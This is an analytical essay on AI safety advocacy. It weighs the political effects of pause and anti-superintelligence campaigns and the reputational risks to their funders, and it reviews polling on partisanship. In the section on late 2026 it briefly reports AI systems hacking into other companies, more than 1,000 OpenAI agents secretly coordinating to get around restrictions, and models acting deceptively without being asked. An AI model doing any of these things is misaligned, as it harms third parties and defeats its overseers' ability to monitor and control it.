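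On December 5, Mills reported, hundreds more people marched from the BBC to Downing Street, and the police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. The organizers this time were Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, and Pull The Plug, which had worked with PauseAI on the February march. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug objects to misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and damage to the environment. It asks for democratic oversight and regulation of AI, but not for a pause, and it doesn't mention extinction. In February, PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, had told marchers that groups with very different concerns had all reached the conclusion "slow down", Transformer reported. Pull The Plug was one of those groups, but about nine months later it was recruiting marchers without calling for a slowdown.

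That day in Stockholm, PauseAI's own demand for a pause still drew several hundred people, according to Techkoll's *Flera hundra demonstrerade i Stockholm för paus i AI-utvecklingen* (2026).

### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

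No government or company has adopted the prohibition. The one definite sign of the statement's influence on legislators is a citation in the findings of the data center bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The bill also cites the institute's 2023 pause letter, which did not persuade any leading company to pause. The bill is unlikely to become law, but the citations suggest that a public statement can help politicians justify legislation long after the news coverage ends.

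### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI's British campaign has the most detailed record. According to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, it started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and had about three staff, who wrote to every lawmaker. By May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The assessment is friendly, since its writers belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI supplied some of the data.

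Among politicians who didn't already support the campaign, 48.5% signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so 40 or 50 politicians probably signed without needing a meeting. The assessment's figure of 8.9% for the share of all parliamentarians who have signed is too high. It appears to count the devolved politicians who signed but omit their colleagues from the total number of parliamentarians. For Westminster alone, the share is between 6% and 7%.

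The statement is milder than ControlAI's aims. Its signatories agree that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver the binding regulation of the most powerful AI that it had already promised, but not a ban. A better test of support for ControlAI's aims came in September 2026, when it published a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is not many fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement. Trevor Levin's warning that radical demands make a group lose credibility doesn't seem to have applied here.

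Staff won most of these signatures by briefing politicians. ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which led to an estimated five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. PauseAI US's counts of calls, emails and meetings measure effort rather than results. At ControlAI's rate, PauseAI US's roughly 5,000 calls and emails would win two to five supporters. Emails may also make politicians more willing to accept a meeting, which the estimate would miss. Still, ControlAI's record is better evidence for expert briefings with a blunt message than for mass mobilization.

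Lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at winning politicians' support. Zero Hour, a climate group, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gathered about 70 Westminster signatures a year for a cause that few politicians had heard of.

The same comparison is less favorable if success is measured by legislation. The campaign with the clearest legislative success in lgonza's comparison was the one that mobilized the public, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask. Starting in May 2005, it got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. Its bill was in the government's program within 18 months and became the Climate Change Act in 2008. The comparison is uneven, though, because Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff and a subject that politicians already accepted.

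ControlAI has helped draft proposed legislation in the UK. In March 2026 Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors put forward an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let a minister order an AI system or data center shut down in an emergency. In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drew up the bill and that such backbench bills very rarely become law. The government refused to support the bill but was "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

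ControlAI's access is also mostly to politicians without executive power. In official disclosures for late 2024 to the end of 2025, Lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that ControlAI's best-known advocate in Parliament, the former MP Luciana Berger, sits in the House of Lords. The Lords has held two debates on superintelligence since the campaign began. In a Lords debate in January 2026, a speaker named ControlAI as part of an emerging coalition (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

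The method seems to work in Canada too. One ControlAI employee reports having briefed more than 135 lawmakers there by November 2026, nearly a third of the country's parliament, and says more than 40 publicly supported the group's statement (Ishual, 2026, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*). Parliamentary committees held hearings on superintelligence with witnesses from ControlAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, but no law has followed so far.

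### The fight over data centers

Opponents of data centers are the only campaigners in this record who have stopped anything from being built. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks this opposition, counted $18 billion in American projects blocked and another $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It found 142 local groups fighting data centers in 24 states.

New York provides the best evidence that public pressure on AI changed an official's decision. Governor Hochul ordered a moratorium two months after saying she wasn't considering one. No new technical discovery explains the change, and her reasons were the same as the campaigners'.

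The opposition has also reached national politics. *Media Monitor* (2026) quoted Newsweek as saying that a nationwide backlash was forcing candidates onto unfamiliar ground. Yet President Trump still supports rapid data centre construction. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), he responded to communities' concerns by promising that technology companies would be good for the places where they build.

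These results do little for AI safety. The $18 billion in blocked projects was at most 6% of what the four biggest technology companies alone planned to invest in 2025, and delayed projects may still be approved. For a donor, the data center fights are mostly evidence that organized residents can beat large companies when the harm is local and the decision belongs to a town board or a governor who wants their votes, two conditions that don't apply to a treaty on superintelligence.

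### The insiders' record

It would be unfair to hold campaigners to a standard that elite policy work can't meet. Supporters of that policy work often cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, the UK's AI Security Institute and the EU's AI Act as successes, which Transformer calls tangible but fragile.

The binding part of Biden's order required developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Biden would probably have issued some order on AI anyway, because ChatGPT had drawn governments' attention to it. But staff at RAND, a research institute that Open Philanthropy had funded, reportedly helped draft the reporting rules, so the insiders did influence the details. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

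The UK institute has lasted longer. It has hired technical staff from the leading companies and inspired similar bodies in other countries. It can't force a company to hand over a model, so it depends on cooperation, but its work may still help to change policy. Out-Law reported that financial regulators around the world issued warnings after the institute and the companies disclosed in 2026 that AI models were taking increasingly sophisticated actions nobody had asked for, including deception. The institute wasn't purely a product of inside work, though. The British government created it in 2023, a few months after the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction had put the subject in the news.

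The EU's rules for general-purpose models are the insiders' strongest example because they are binding and still in force. The Future of Life Institute was pressing for rules on such models before ChatGPT came out, and a draft from late 2021 already mentioned the models. ChatGPT would probably have led negotiators to add rules anyway, though perhaps weaker ones. The EU has since moved to delay parts of the AI Act, mainly those covering high-risk uses such as software that screens job applicants.

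American states have also passed binding rules. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of what they call the three strongest state laws said that recent incidents should be a warning to everyone. California's SB 53 passed before those incidents and without a mass movement, and it requires fairly little of developers.

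Voluntary company promises, another of Muehlhauser's examples of success, can be of some unexpected help to politicians who want binding rules, even after a company breaks them. Anthropic has dropped its implied commitment to pause unilaterally. But when Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence, Sanders's office quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and said the bill would hold the companies to them.

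Insiders have therefore done more than campaigners to change the law, though they have also had far more money. None of their successes lets a government stop a dangerous project before a company trains the model, except perhaps in a limited way in Europe.

### Who gets the credit for late 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI systems began to do some of the things campaigners had warned about. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their systems had hacked into other companies. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had secretly coordinated to get around its restrictions, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

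It is very hard to tell what the campaigns achieved, because the same incidents alarmed the public, politicians and the companies' own staff. A protest may come shortly before a policy because both have the same cause. The stated reasons for the Sanders and Casar bill are the incidents and the broken promises, not the protests. Company employees also pressed for government action. In July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several employees later endorsed the bill (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

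On September 29, six AI companies signed a one-page voluntary agreement with President Trump that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. This is fairly strong evidence that the behavior of AI systems was the main cause of the agreement.

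Some evidence also points to pressure from inside the industry. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had been calling for more oversight, which Trump had resisted, and the accord gave them a little of what they wanted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

Nothing comparable connects the accord to public campaigns. Voluntary agreements are a common way to head off a law, but the bill whose text Sanders and Casar had released six days earlier had so little chance in a Republican Congress that it was hardly a threat. With the midterm elections five weeks away, Trump may have wanted to look as if he was doing something about AI, but that would be an effect of public opinion in general, which the incidents had also changed. The accord is not binding in any case, although in December the White House set a deadline for the companies to hire outside auditors.

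**Burnham's call for human control.** On November 30, Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an agreement. The campaigners have a much better claim to credit here, because this was roughly what they had asked for. Earlier in the year Sobel, who supports ControlAI's campaign, had written that AI safety must be part of that presidency. In September, eleven weeks before Burnham's announcement, ControlAI published a letter making the same request on behalf of more than 70 MPs and peers.

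The match between ControlAI's request and the result doesn't prove that one led to the other. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and a prime minister who wanted an international agreement would naturally think of the G20 without ControlAI's help. Burnham also left out the ban, which was the harder half of the letter. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the government had been struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. A call for human control may have appealed to ministers then because nobody objects to it.

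PauseAI had marched to Downing Street nine days before the announcement and protested there in September. There is no sign that either protest affected Burnham's plans, and nine days is little time to plan an international initiative. If campaigners influenced him, it was more likely through the briefings and the letter.

On the same day as Burnham's call, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. Techkoll reported that by December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing shared limits.

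There is strong evidence that the technology and insiders helped bring about the proposal. Some of the worst incidents were OpenAI's own. According to Basu, Altman had postponed the company's stock listing two months before the proposal, until it could "make confident safety decisions", on the same day that the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings. The suggested measure of ability came from OpenAI's chief scientist. A staff revolt had also already helped persuade Brockman to withdraw a planned gift to the super PAC Leading the Future.

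Public hostility may have mattered as well. Leading the Future's candidates had done badly in competitive races four weeks earlier. A company that expects voters to demand strict rules has good reason to offer milder ones first. But the voters' anger was largely about data centers and jobs, and pause campaigns were responsible for only a small part of it.

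## Whether funding campaigns damages a funder's reputation

Large AI safety funders have mostly stayed away from pause campaigns, but critics have still attacked them for their research grants and policy fellowships. Avoiding the campaigns has protected them less from criticism than from the rarer risk of being publicly linked to someone who turns violent.

A controversial grant can hurt the donor, who may lose standing or become a political target. It can also hurt the donor's other grantees, if critics lump a chip-policy researcher together with protesters who block doors. And it can hurt AI safety as a whole, if officials come to distrust anyone who warns about AI, including groups the donor never funded.

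### What Moskovitz said about unpopular grants

In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a few areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving. The announcement named research on whether digital minds could matter morally, and people who knew the grantees said the withdrawal also covered work on wild animals and on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Nobody mentioned pause campaigns, but Moskovitz's reasons for withdrawing could apply to them too.

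He objected to many readers' view that he was simply avoiding bad publicity. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital", and he no longer wanted to explain and defend unpopular grants for work he wasn't convinced by. He also thought some grants created problems for other people. Research on digital minds, for example, could make the public think that AI safety was about *Terminator* scenarios.

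In 2019 Moskovitz and Tuna funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin, but he said that people in the city still largely reviled the couple for the connection and that a public clarification helped only a little. He once suggested endowing an independent body to make the riskier grants, but his team told him that critics would hold him responsible for those too.

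Some people doubted that the cuts would help. One reader pointed out that most of the recent bad press had been about areas Good Ventures would keep funding. Oliver Habryka, whose nonprofit runs the website LessWrong, argued that the strange-sounding research had helped attract other big donors, including Tallinn and Buterin, so dropping it could lose the field money and respect.

Good Ventures partly reversed itself in October 2025, when it became willing to fund work on digital minds and, case by case, a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. His recommended grant to PauseAI came the next year. He had always said he hoped other donors would pay for what he wouldn't, but by then he was apparently willing to be publicly listed as a supporter of a protest group.

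### Violent and disruptive incidents

In 2025 the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, whom it had hired to work on public engagement, after critics drew attention to inflammatory remarks about AI laboratories on his podcast. Ending the association was fairly simple because he was a single employee.

That November, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during an argument in which, Goldman reports, he had suggested abandoning nonviolence. Stop AI expelled him. When he disappeared, the group feared he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police. OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

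In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home and then went to OpenAI's headquarters. He had joined PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. In one, from December 2025, he wrote that it was "time to actually act". PauseAI condemned the attack, said he had never been a member, and said none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Elmore added that the server was separate from PauseAI US's own channels. Stop AI said he had also joined its online forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

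The man's connection to PauseAI was thin, at 34 messages in two years, but it was enough to put the group in the news. In the article about the attack, Goldman also named the Future of Life Institute as PauseAI's largest funder, though without suggesting that the institute was to blame. This is mild damage to a donor's reputation, and it would have been worse if the man had been a paid organizer.

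Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter called AI Panic, thinks the campaigners bear some responsibility. She told Goldman that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame such acts on the existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He warned that ignoring people's concerns can also feed extremism.

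If Weiss-Blatt is right, a funder can't escape blame by avoiding protest groups, because her argument applies equally to books, podcasts and the 2023 statement on extinction, for which Open Philanthropy's staff helped find signatories. Lawful campaigns may even reduce the danger if Lubrano is right. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do", which is plausible but untested.

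Nonviolent disruption is more common. Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 (Wilkins, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, 2026). A donor that refuses to fund groups that do this can still suffer damage to its reputation, because outsiders confuse them with the groups it does fund. Even in a debate among people who follow AI safety closely, one critic attacked PauseAI for an "abysmal press release" that Stop AI had written.

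There is little sign that the attack on Altman's home turned politicians against the campaigners' demands. ControlAI's letter to Burnham and the Sanders and Casar bill both came five months later. The attack didn't deter donors either, since PauseAI's two largest recommended grants also came after it. But nobody surveyed officials before and after the attack, and some may have quietly stopped answering campaigners' emails.

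### The dispute over attacks on individuals

When the international PauseAI organization withdrew its support for Elmore's leadership of PauseAI US, it objected to attacks that targeted people's character rather than their actions. A campaign that insults people at AI companies, or researchers who work with them, may lose allies it needs. One critic called PauseAI's protest chants juvenile and thought they would make the whole field look foolish.

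PauseAI US has a serious case too. Felix De Simone, its organizing director, told Transformer that some people in AI safety still see certain AI companies as "good guys", although all the leading ones are running the same dangerous race. If he is right, going easy on people at Anthropic because they are friends or former colleagues would be favoritism. Elmore has also argued that scientific consensus on a danger forms partly because people act as if the issue matters and fight the industry's efforts to obscure it.

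Complaints about tone can also be exaggerated. The same critic first said that PauseAI's protesters called Altman and Amodei evil, then conceded that in the video they chanted that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, were "reckless". Another reader found that tame for a protest. Because "reckless" is a judgment of what someone is doing, the international organization would probably accept it but not "evil".

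This dispute is awkward for a large funder because the people a campaign names may be its own grantees or advisers. Elmore has publicly accused Open Philanthropy of lying to her. A foundation that funded her campaign could be paying for attacks on its colleagues, but refusing could look like punishment for her criticism.

### Attacks on expert work

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was helping to pay for more than a dozen AI fellows, whom the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative dangers and steer them toward rules that suited the leading AI companies. Funding fellowships is very different from funding protests, but it still brought Open Philanthropy hostile national coverage.

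In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, broadened the charge by arguing that donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI, Fortune (2025) reported. He relied on Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups, traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, and named Open Philanthropy as by far the largest. Open Philanthropy objected. PauseAI's spending up to mid-2026 was less than 0.1% of that $1 billion, and most of the rest can't have gone to protests either, so Sacks was treating research and policy grants as a publicity campaign.

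By May 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, had claimed a larger figure: $5.9 billion spent by the effective altruism movement in six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and many AI safety donors have ties to the movement. The total covers political causes, lobbying and nonprofit grants in general, so it is a poor guide to spending on AI, let alone on campaigns.

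In September 2026, critics attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) calls such evaluators a partisan class of supposedly neutral experts and compares them to researchers who worked against online disinformation.

For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets from this period. Attacks on METR and effective altruism jumped right after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a very widely shared warning. Anthropic's chief executive had also published an essay in favor of pacing AI development. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the White House, though others had none. Johnston is an AI safety advocate and picked the accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so his analysis can't show how much of the overall criticism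 was coordinated. The timing does suggest that the resignation and the essay started the backlash, rather than a protest.

The White House joined in by sharing a Pentagon account's post calling for "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax at around the same time. He still signed the voluntary safety accord, so AI safety's unpopularity with the administration evidently didn't rule out progress there.

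Critics also ignore the distinctions that funders make. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) describes political committees, philanthropies, research nonprofits and advocacy groups as parts of one premeditated effort to win public support for a slowdown.

Abstaining may still protect a funder's reputation, despite these attacks. The large funders had spent nearly all their money on experts, so critics had little else to attack, and paying for marches might have made the attacks worse. Abstaining also gives a funder a good defense against Sacks's accusation, because its published grants show that it didn't pay for protests. It would lose that defense if it started paying for mass mobilization.

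Some of the harm to other grantees is probably real. Abi Olvera, a former diplomat, complains in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that outsiders judge the movement by a "loudest minority" who think AI will probably kill everyone. Most people she knows in AI safety work on narrower problems such as chips and cybersecurity, and many would rather not have the label. But her main example of the minority's view is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and funders can't prevent such books by refusing to pay for marches.

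### Accusations of astroturfing

A donor can be blamed for a campaign it did not directly fund, as happened with Humans First. The Center for AI Safety incubated the group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. Two people from the center incorporated it in January 2026, and that spring it became a conservative organization under Trump ally Amy Kremer. The Washington Examiner traced its early funding to Open Philanthropy.

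The Dossier, a partisan outlet, then accused Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement. *Astroturf and EA Dollars* cites more than $12 million that Moskovitz had given the Center for AI Safety. Kremer replied that Moskovitz hadn't given the center anything for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that her group had taken no money from him. If she is right, critics linked Moskovitz to Humans First through old grants to another organization, much as San Franciscans had linked him to Boudin.

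Another group, Irreplaceable, faced the same accusation within a week of its launch in August 2026. It wanted AI paused and put under public control, and it was recruiting students to lead walkouts at more than 100 colleges. *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026) reported that the group was offering organizers $2,000 a week and didn't disclose its donors. One of Irreplaceable's strategists also worked at the Center for AI Safety, and the founder of an AI safety fellowship had said the group originated at the center.

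Some of the article's criticisms are weak. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, without showing that he had any connection to the group. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including Public Citizen and National Nurses United, which have their own members. The complaint about donor secrecy is fairer, because a student deciding whether to walk out might reasonably want to know who was paying for the campaign.

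The AI industry's supporters face similar accusations. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group that opposes big technology companies, cited a WIRED report that the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future had used vendors to cultivate left-leaning influencers without disclosing who was paying. Tech Oversight also blamed Leading the Future for a fake news site whose "reporters" were AI bots. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that the site condemned PauseAI after the attack on Altman's home, and relies on an investigation that named OpenAI as the site's likely backer.

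Openly paying people to spread a message is ordinary advertising. ControlAI sponsored an episode of the popular science channel SciShow, and the episode got 1.8 million views. ControlAI's chief executive openly discussed the strategy with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### When radicals help moderates

Research on the radical flank effect is relevant to whether other groups' protests would hurt a donor's moderate grantees. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about the climate. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a second group in the same movement. The experiments varied how radical the second group's demands and tactics were.

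The moderate group gained support when the second group used radical tactics, such as damaging property. People saw the moderate group as more reasonable by comparison, so they identified with it more. Radical demands from the second group didn't have this effect.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movements that used them. A donor who funds a blockade could therefore damage its own grantee, even if the blockade benefits donors who fund more moderate groups.

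In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek et al., 2024) surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after the disruption. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

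The three-point rise is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the news. A United Nations climate summit was also under way that week, which could have raised support for environmental groups by itself. Some of the researchers worked at Social Change Lab, which is sympathetic to protest. Still, the result gives no sign that the blockade hurt Friends of the Earth.

PauseAI combines a radical demand with lawful tactics. Going by the 2022 experiments, the demand alone should neither help nor hurt moderate groups much, which gives less reason for either Levin's worry or campaigners' hope of a positive flank effect. But the participants were members of the public, and Levin was talking about officials, who may react differently.

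Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, who worked on the Just Stop Oil study, told Transformer that a radical flank helps when it draws more attention to an issue, but can hurt when people act violently, because the whole movement then looks bad. She cited Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads in 2021, as a helpful example. The public disliked the blockades, but her organization credits them with putting home insulation on the agenda, and more moderate groups then made progress on it.

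The experimental results seem more favorable to violence than Rogers's view, since the radical tactics tested included it. But Wasow found that violent protests reduced the Democratic vote in 1968, and that finding should count for more than participants' reactions to a written description because it draws on real riots and elections.

The effect also depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. Friends of the Earth was about half a century old and had a quite different name from Just Stop Oil. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI are easy to confuse, and critics like Sacks treat everyone with the same donors as one organization. If a single foundation funded both the protesters and the policy experts, the experts might lose the benefit of the contrast and share the blame.

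### Why size matters

A large funder has more to lose from a scandal than a small one. Suppose a $1 million campaign grant has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that makes all the donor's other work 5% less effective for a year. For a donor who gives away $400 million a year, as Coefficient did in 2025, the expected loss is 10% × 5% × $400 million, or $2 million. The campaign would have to do three times as much good as the donor's usual grants to be worth funding. For a donor who gives away $10 million a year, the expected loss is $50,000, and the campaign would have to do only 5% more good.

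These percentages are invented, and the 10% should cover only scandals that wouldn't happen without the grant. If critics would attack the funder anyway, the added chance might be closer to 1%. The large donor's expected loss would then be $200,000, and a campaign 20% better than its usual grants would be worth funding.

The example also understates the risk that small donors pose to everyone else. A small donor that counts only the harm to its own grantees will ignore the harm to Coefficient's. If large funders leave the campaigns to small ones, they protect their own reputations, but a badly run campaign could still hurt their grantees, and the large funders would have no influence over how carefully it was run.

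### How a funder can limit the damage

Giving anonymously is the most obvious way for a funder to protect its reputation, but it can backfire. Public First's nonprofit arm, Public First Action, passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticizes Public First for running a "dark money" vehicle while demanding transparency from AI companies. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so a hostile newspaper would probably be harsher.

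The other options have costs too:

| What the funder does | What it protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gives through independent evaluators, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does | The impression that the donor picked the group | The donor has less say, and critics may blame it anyway |
| Gives anonymously | Being named in news coverage | A worse story if the secret comes out |
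| Publishes every grant and the reasons for it | Charges of astroturfing | A permanent public link to the group |
| Requires training in nonviolence, forum moderation and an emergency plan | Violence and slow responses to it | Staff time, and a group that looks more like the donor's creation |
| Starts a new group | Old quarrels and past incidents | Suspicion that the group is fake, as with Humans First |
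| Leaves campaigns to other donors | Direct association | Less money for the campaigns and no influence over their conduct |

Publishing the grant and requiring an emergency plan would work well together. A critic can't expose a grant that the funder has already announced, and a plan lets the funder show that it prepared if an incident happens. Stop AI did much of what such a plan should require when it expelled Kirchner and warned the police and OpenAI. A funder could ask any group it supports to agree in advance to take the same steps, and could state publicly what conduct would end the grant.

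## Whether public campaigns make AI a partisan issue

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Some people in AI safety worry that every binding rule will be as easy to reverse as that order if one party adopts their cause and the other comes to oppose it. Rules would pass only when the supportive party controlled the government, and the other party would repeal them when it returned to power.

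*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* cites climate change as a warning of how an issue can become partisan. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades presenting climate change as a left-wing pet cause, and the left already liked the remedies, such as regulation and international agreements. Binding rules on AI would take much the same form.

A law that only one party supports can survive if enough people benefit from it. Congress passed the final health care reform bill in 2010 without any Republican votes, and Republicans failed to repeal it in 2017 even though they held the presidency and both houses. By then, millions of people had insurance they didn't want to lose. A limit on training AI models would have few such defenders. A treaty would also need two thirds of the Senate, which one party is very unlikely to hold.

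The worry that public campaigns make AI a partisan issue is a reason to avoid them only if public opinion on AI is becoming partisan, campaigns help to cause that, and opinion would stay less partisan without them.

### How far voters have divided

The gap between the parties depends heavily on what pollsters ask. In a March 2026 poll reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026), Republicans were slightly more in favor of regulating AI than Democrats. But in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from about the same time, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little. Some Republicans may have taken that question as a criticism of Trump.

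The parties were closer on keeping safety rules even if the rules slowed AI down (Gallup) and on government review of AI models (a poll reported by the Fort Worth Star-Telegram). They were further apart on the speed of AI development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*) and on working with other countries (Fox News, *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*).

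| Position | Date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep AI safety rules even if development slows | 2025 | 88% | 79% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% |
| Favor regulating AI | March 2026 | 56% | 61% |
| Coordinate with other countries on AI | May 2026 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Support a formal review process for AI models | June 2026 | 76% | 64% |
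| AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76% | 54% |

Most Republicans took the cautious side on everything except working with other countries. That exception is a serious problem for pause campaigns because they want a treaty. In another September poll, 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on slowing down if that meant falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to want to stay ahead of countries such as China. A Republican can therefore agree with PauseAI about the danger but reject its treaty, and a domestic testing law would win Republican support more easily.

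Trends are harder to find, because few pollsters have repeated a question and published the answers by party. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* is the best source. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 46% to 51%, while the Republican share fell from 59% to 50%. Because the parties converged by moving in opposite directions, they may since have moved apart again.

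Pew asked the question again in June 2026, but *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports the answers by age instead of party. Concern among adults under 30 had risen to 55%, from 39% two years earlier. Young adults lean Democratic, so age differences may explain part of the gap between the parties.

Opinions of the government have changed more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI well rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Trump returned to office in between, so the answers probably reflect opinions of him more than opinions of AI. Democrats are now also 12 points more likely than Republicans to doubt that companies will develop AI responsibly. That gap is new, and it is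 better evidence that AI itself is becoming partisan.

Neither party is clearly more trusted on AI yet. In the September poll that Labow describes, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that only about half of each party's own supporters thought their side would handle AI better. A different poll that month gave Republicans a small edge, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026).

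The Annenberg center also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, where Democrats were still 65 points more likely than Republicans to say yes.

### Elected officials

Local US officials were already divided by party on AI policy before PauseAI existed. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023 in which party strongly predicted which AI policies officials supported. The partisan gap did not change detectably between the two years.

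State legislators seemed more united. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 of them from late 2021 and early 2022, which found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. Only about 2% of those invited took part, so the sample may have favored legislators interested in AI.

In December 2025, five months after the Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulated AI and withhold money from them, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026).

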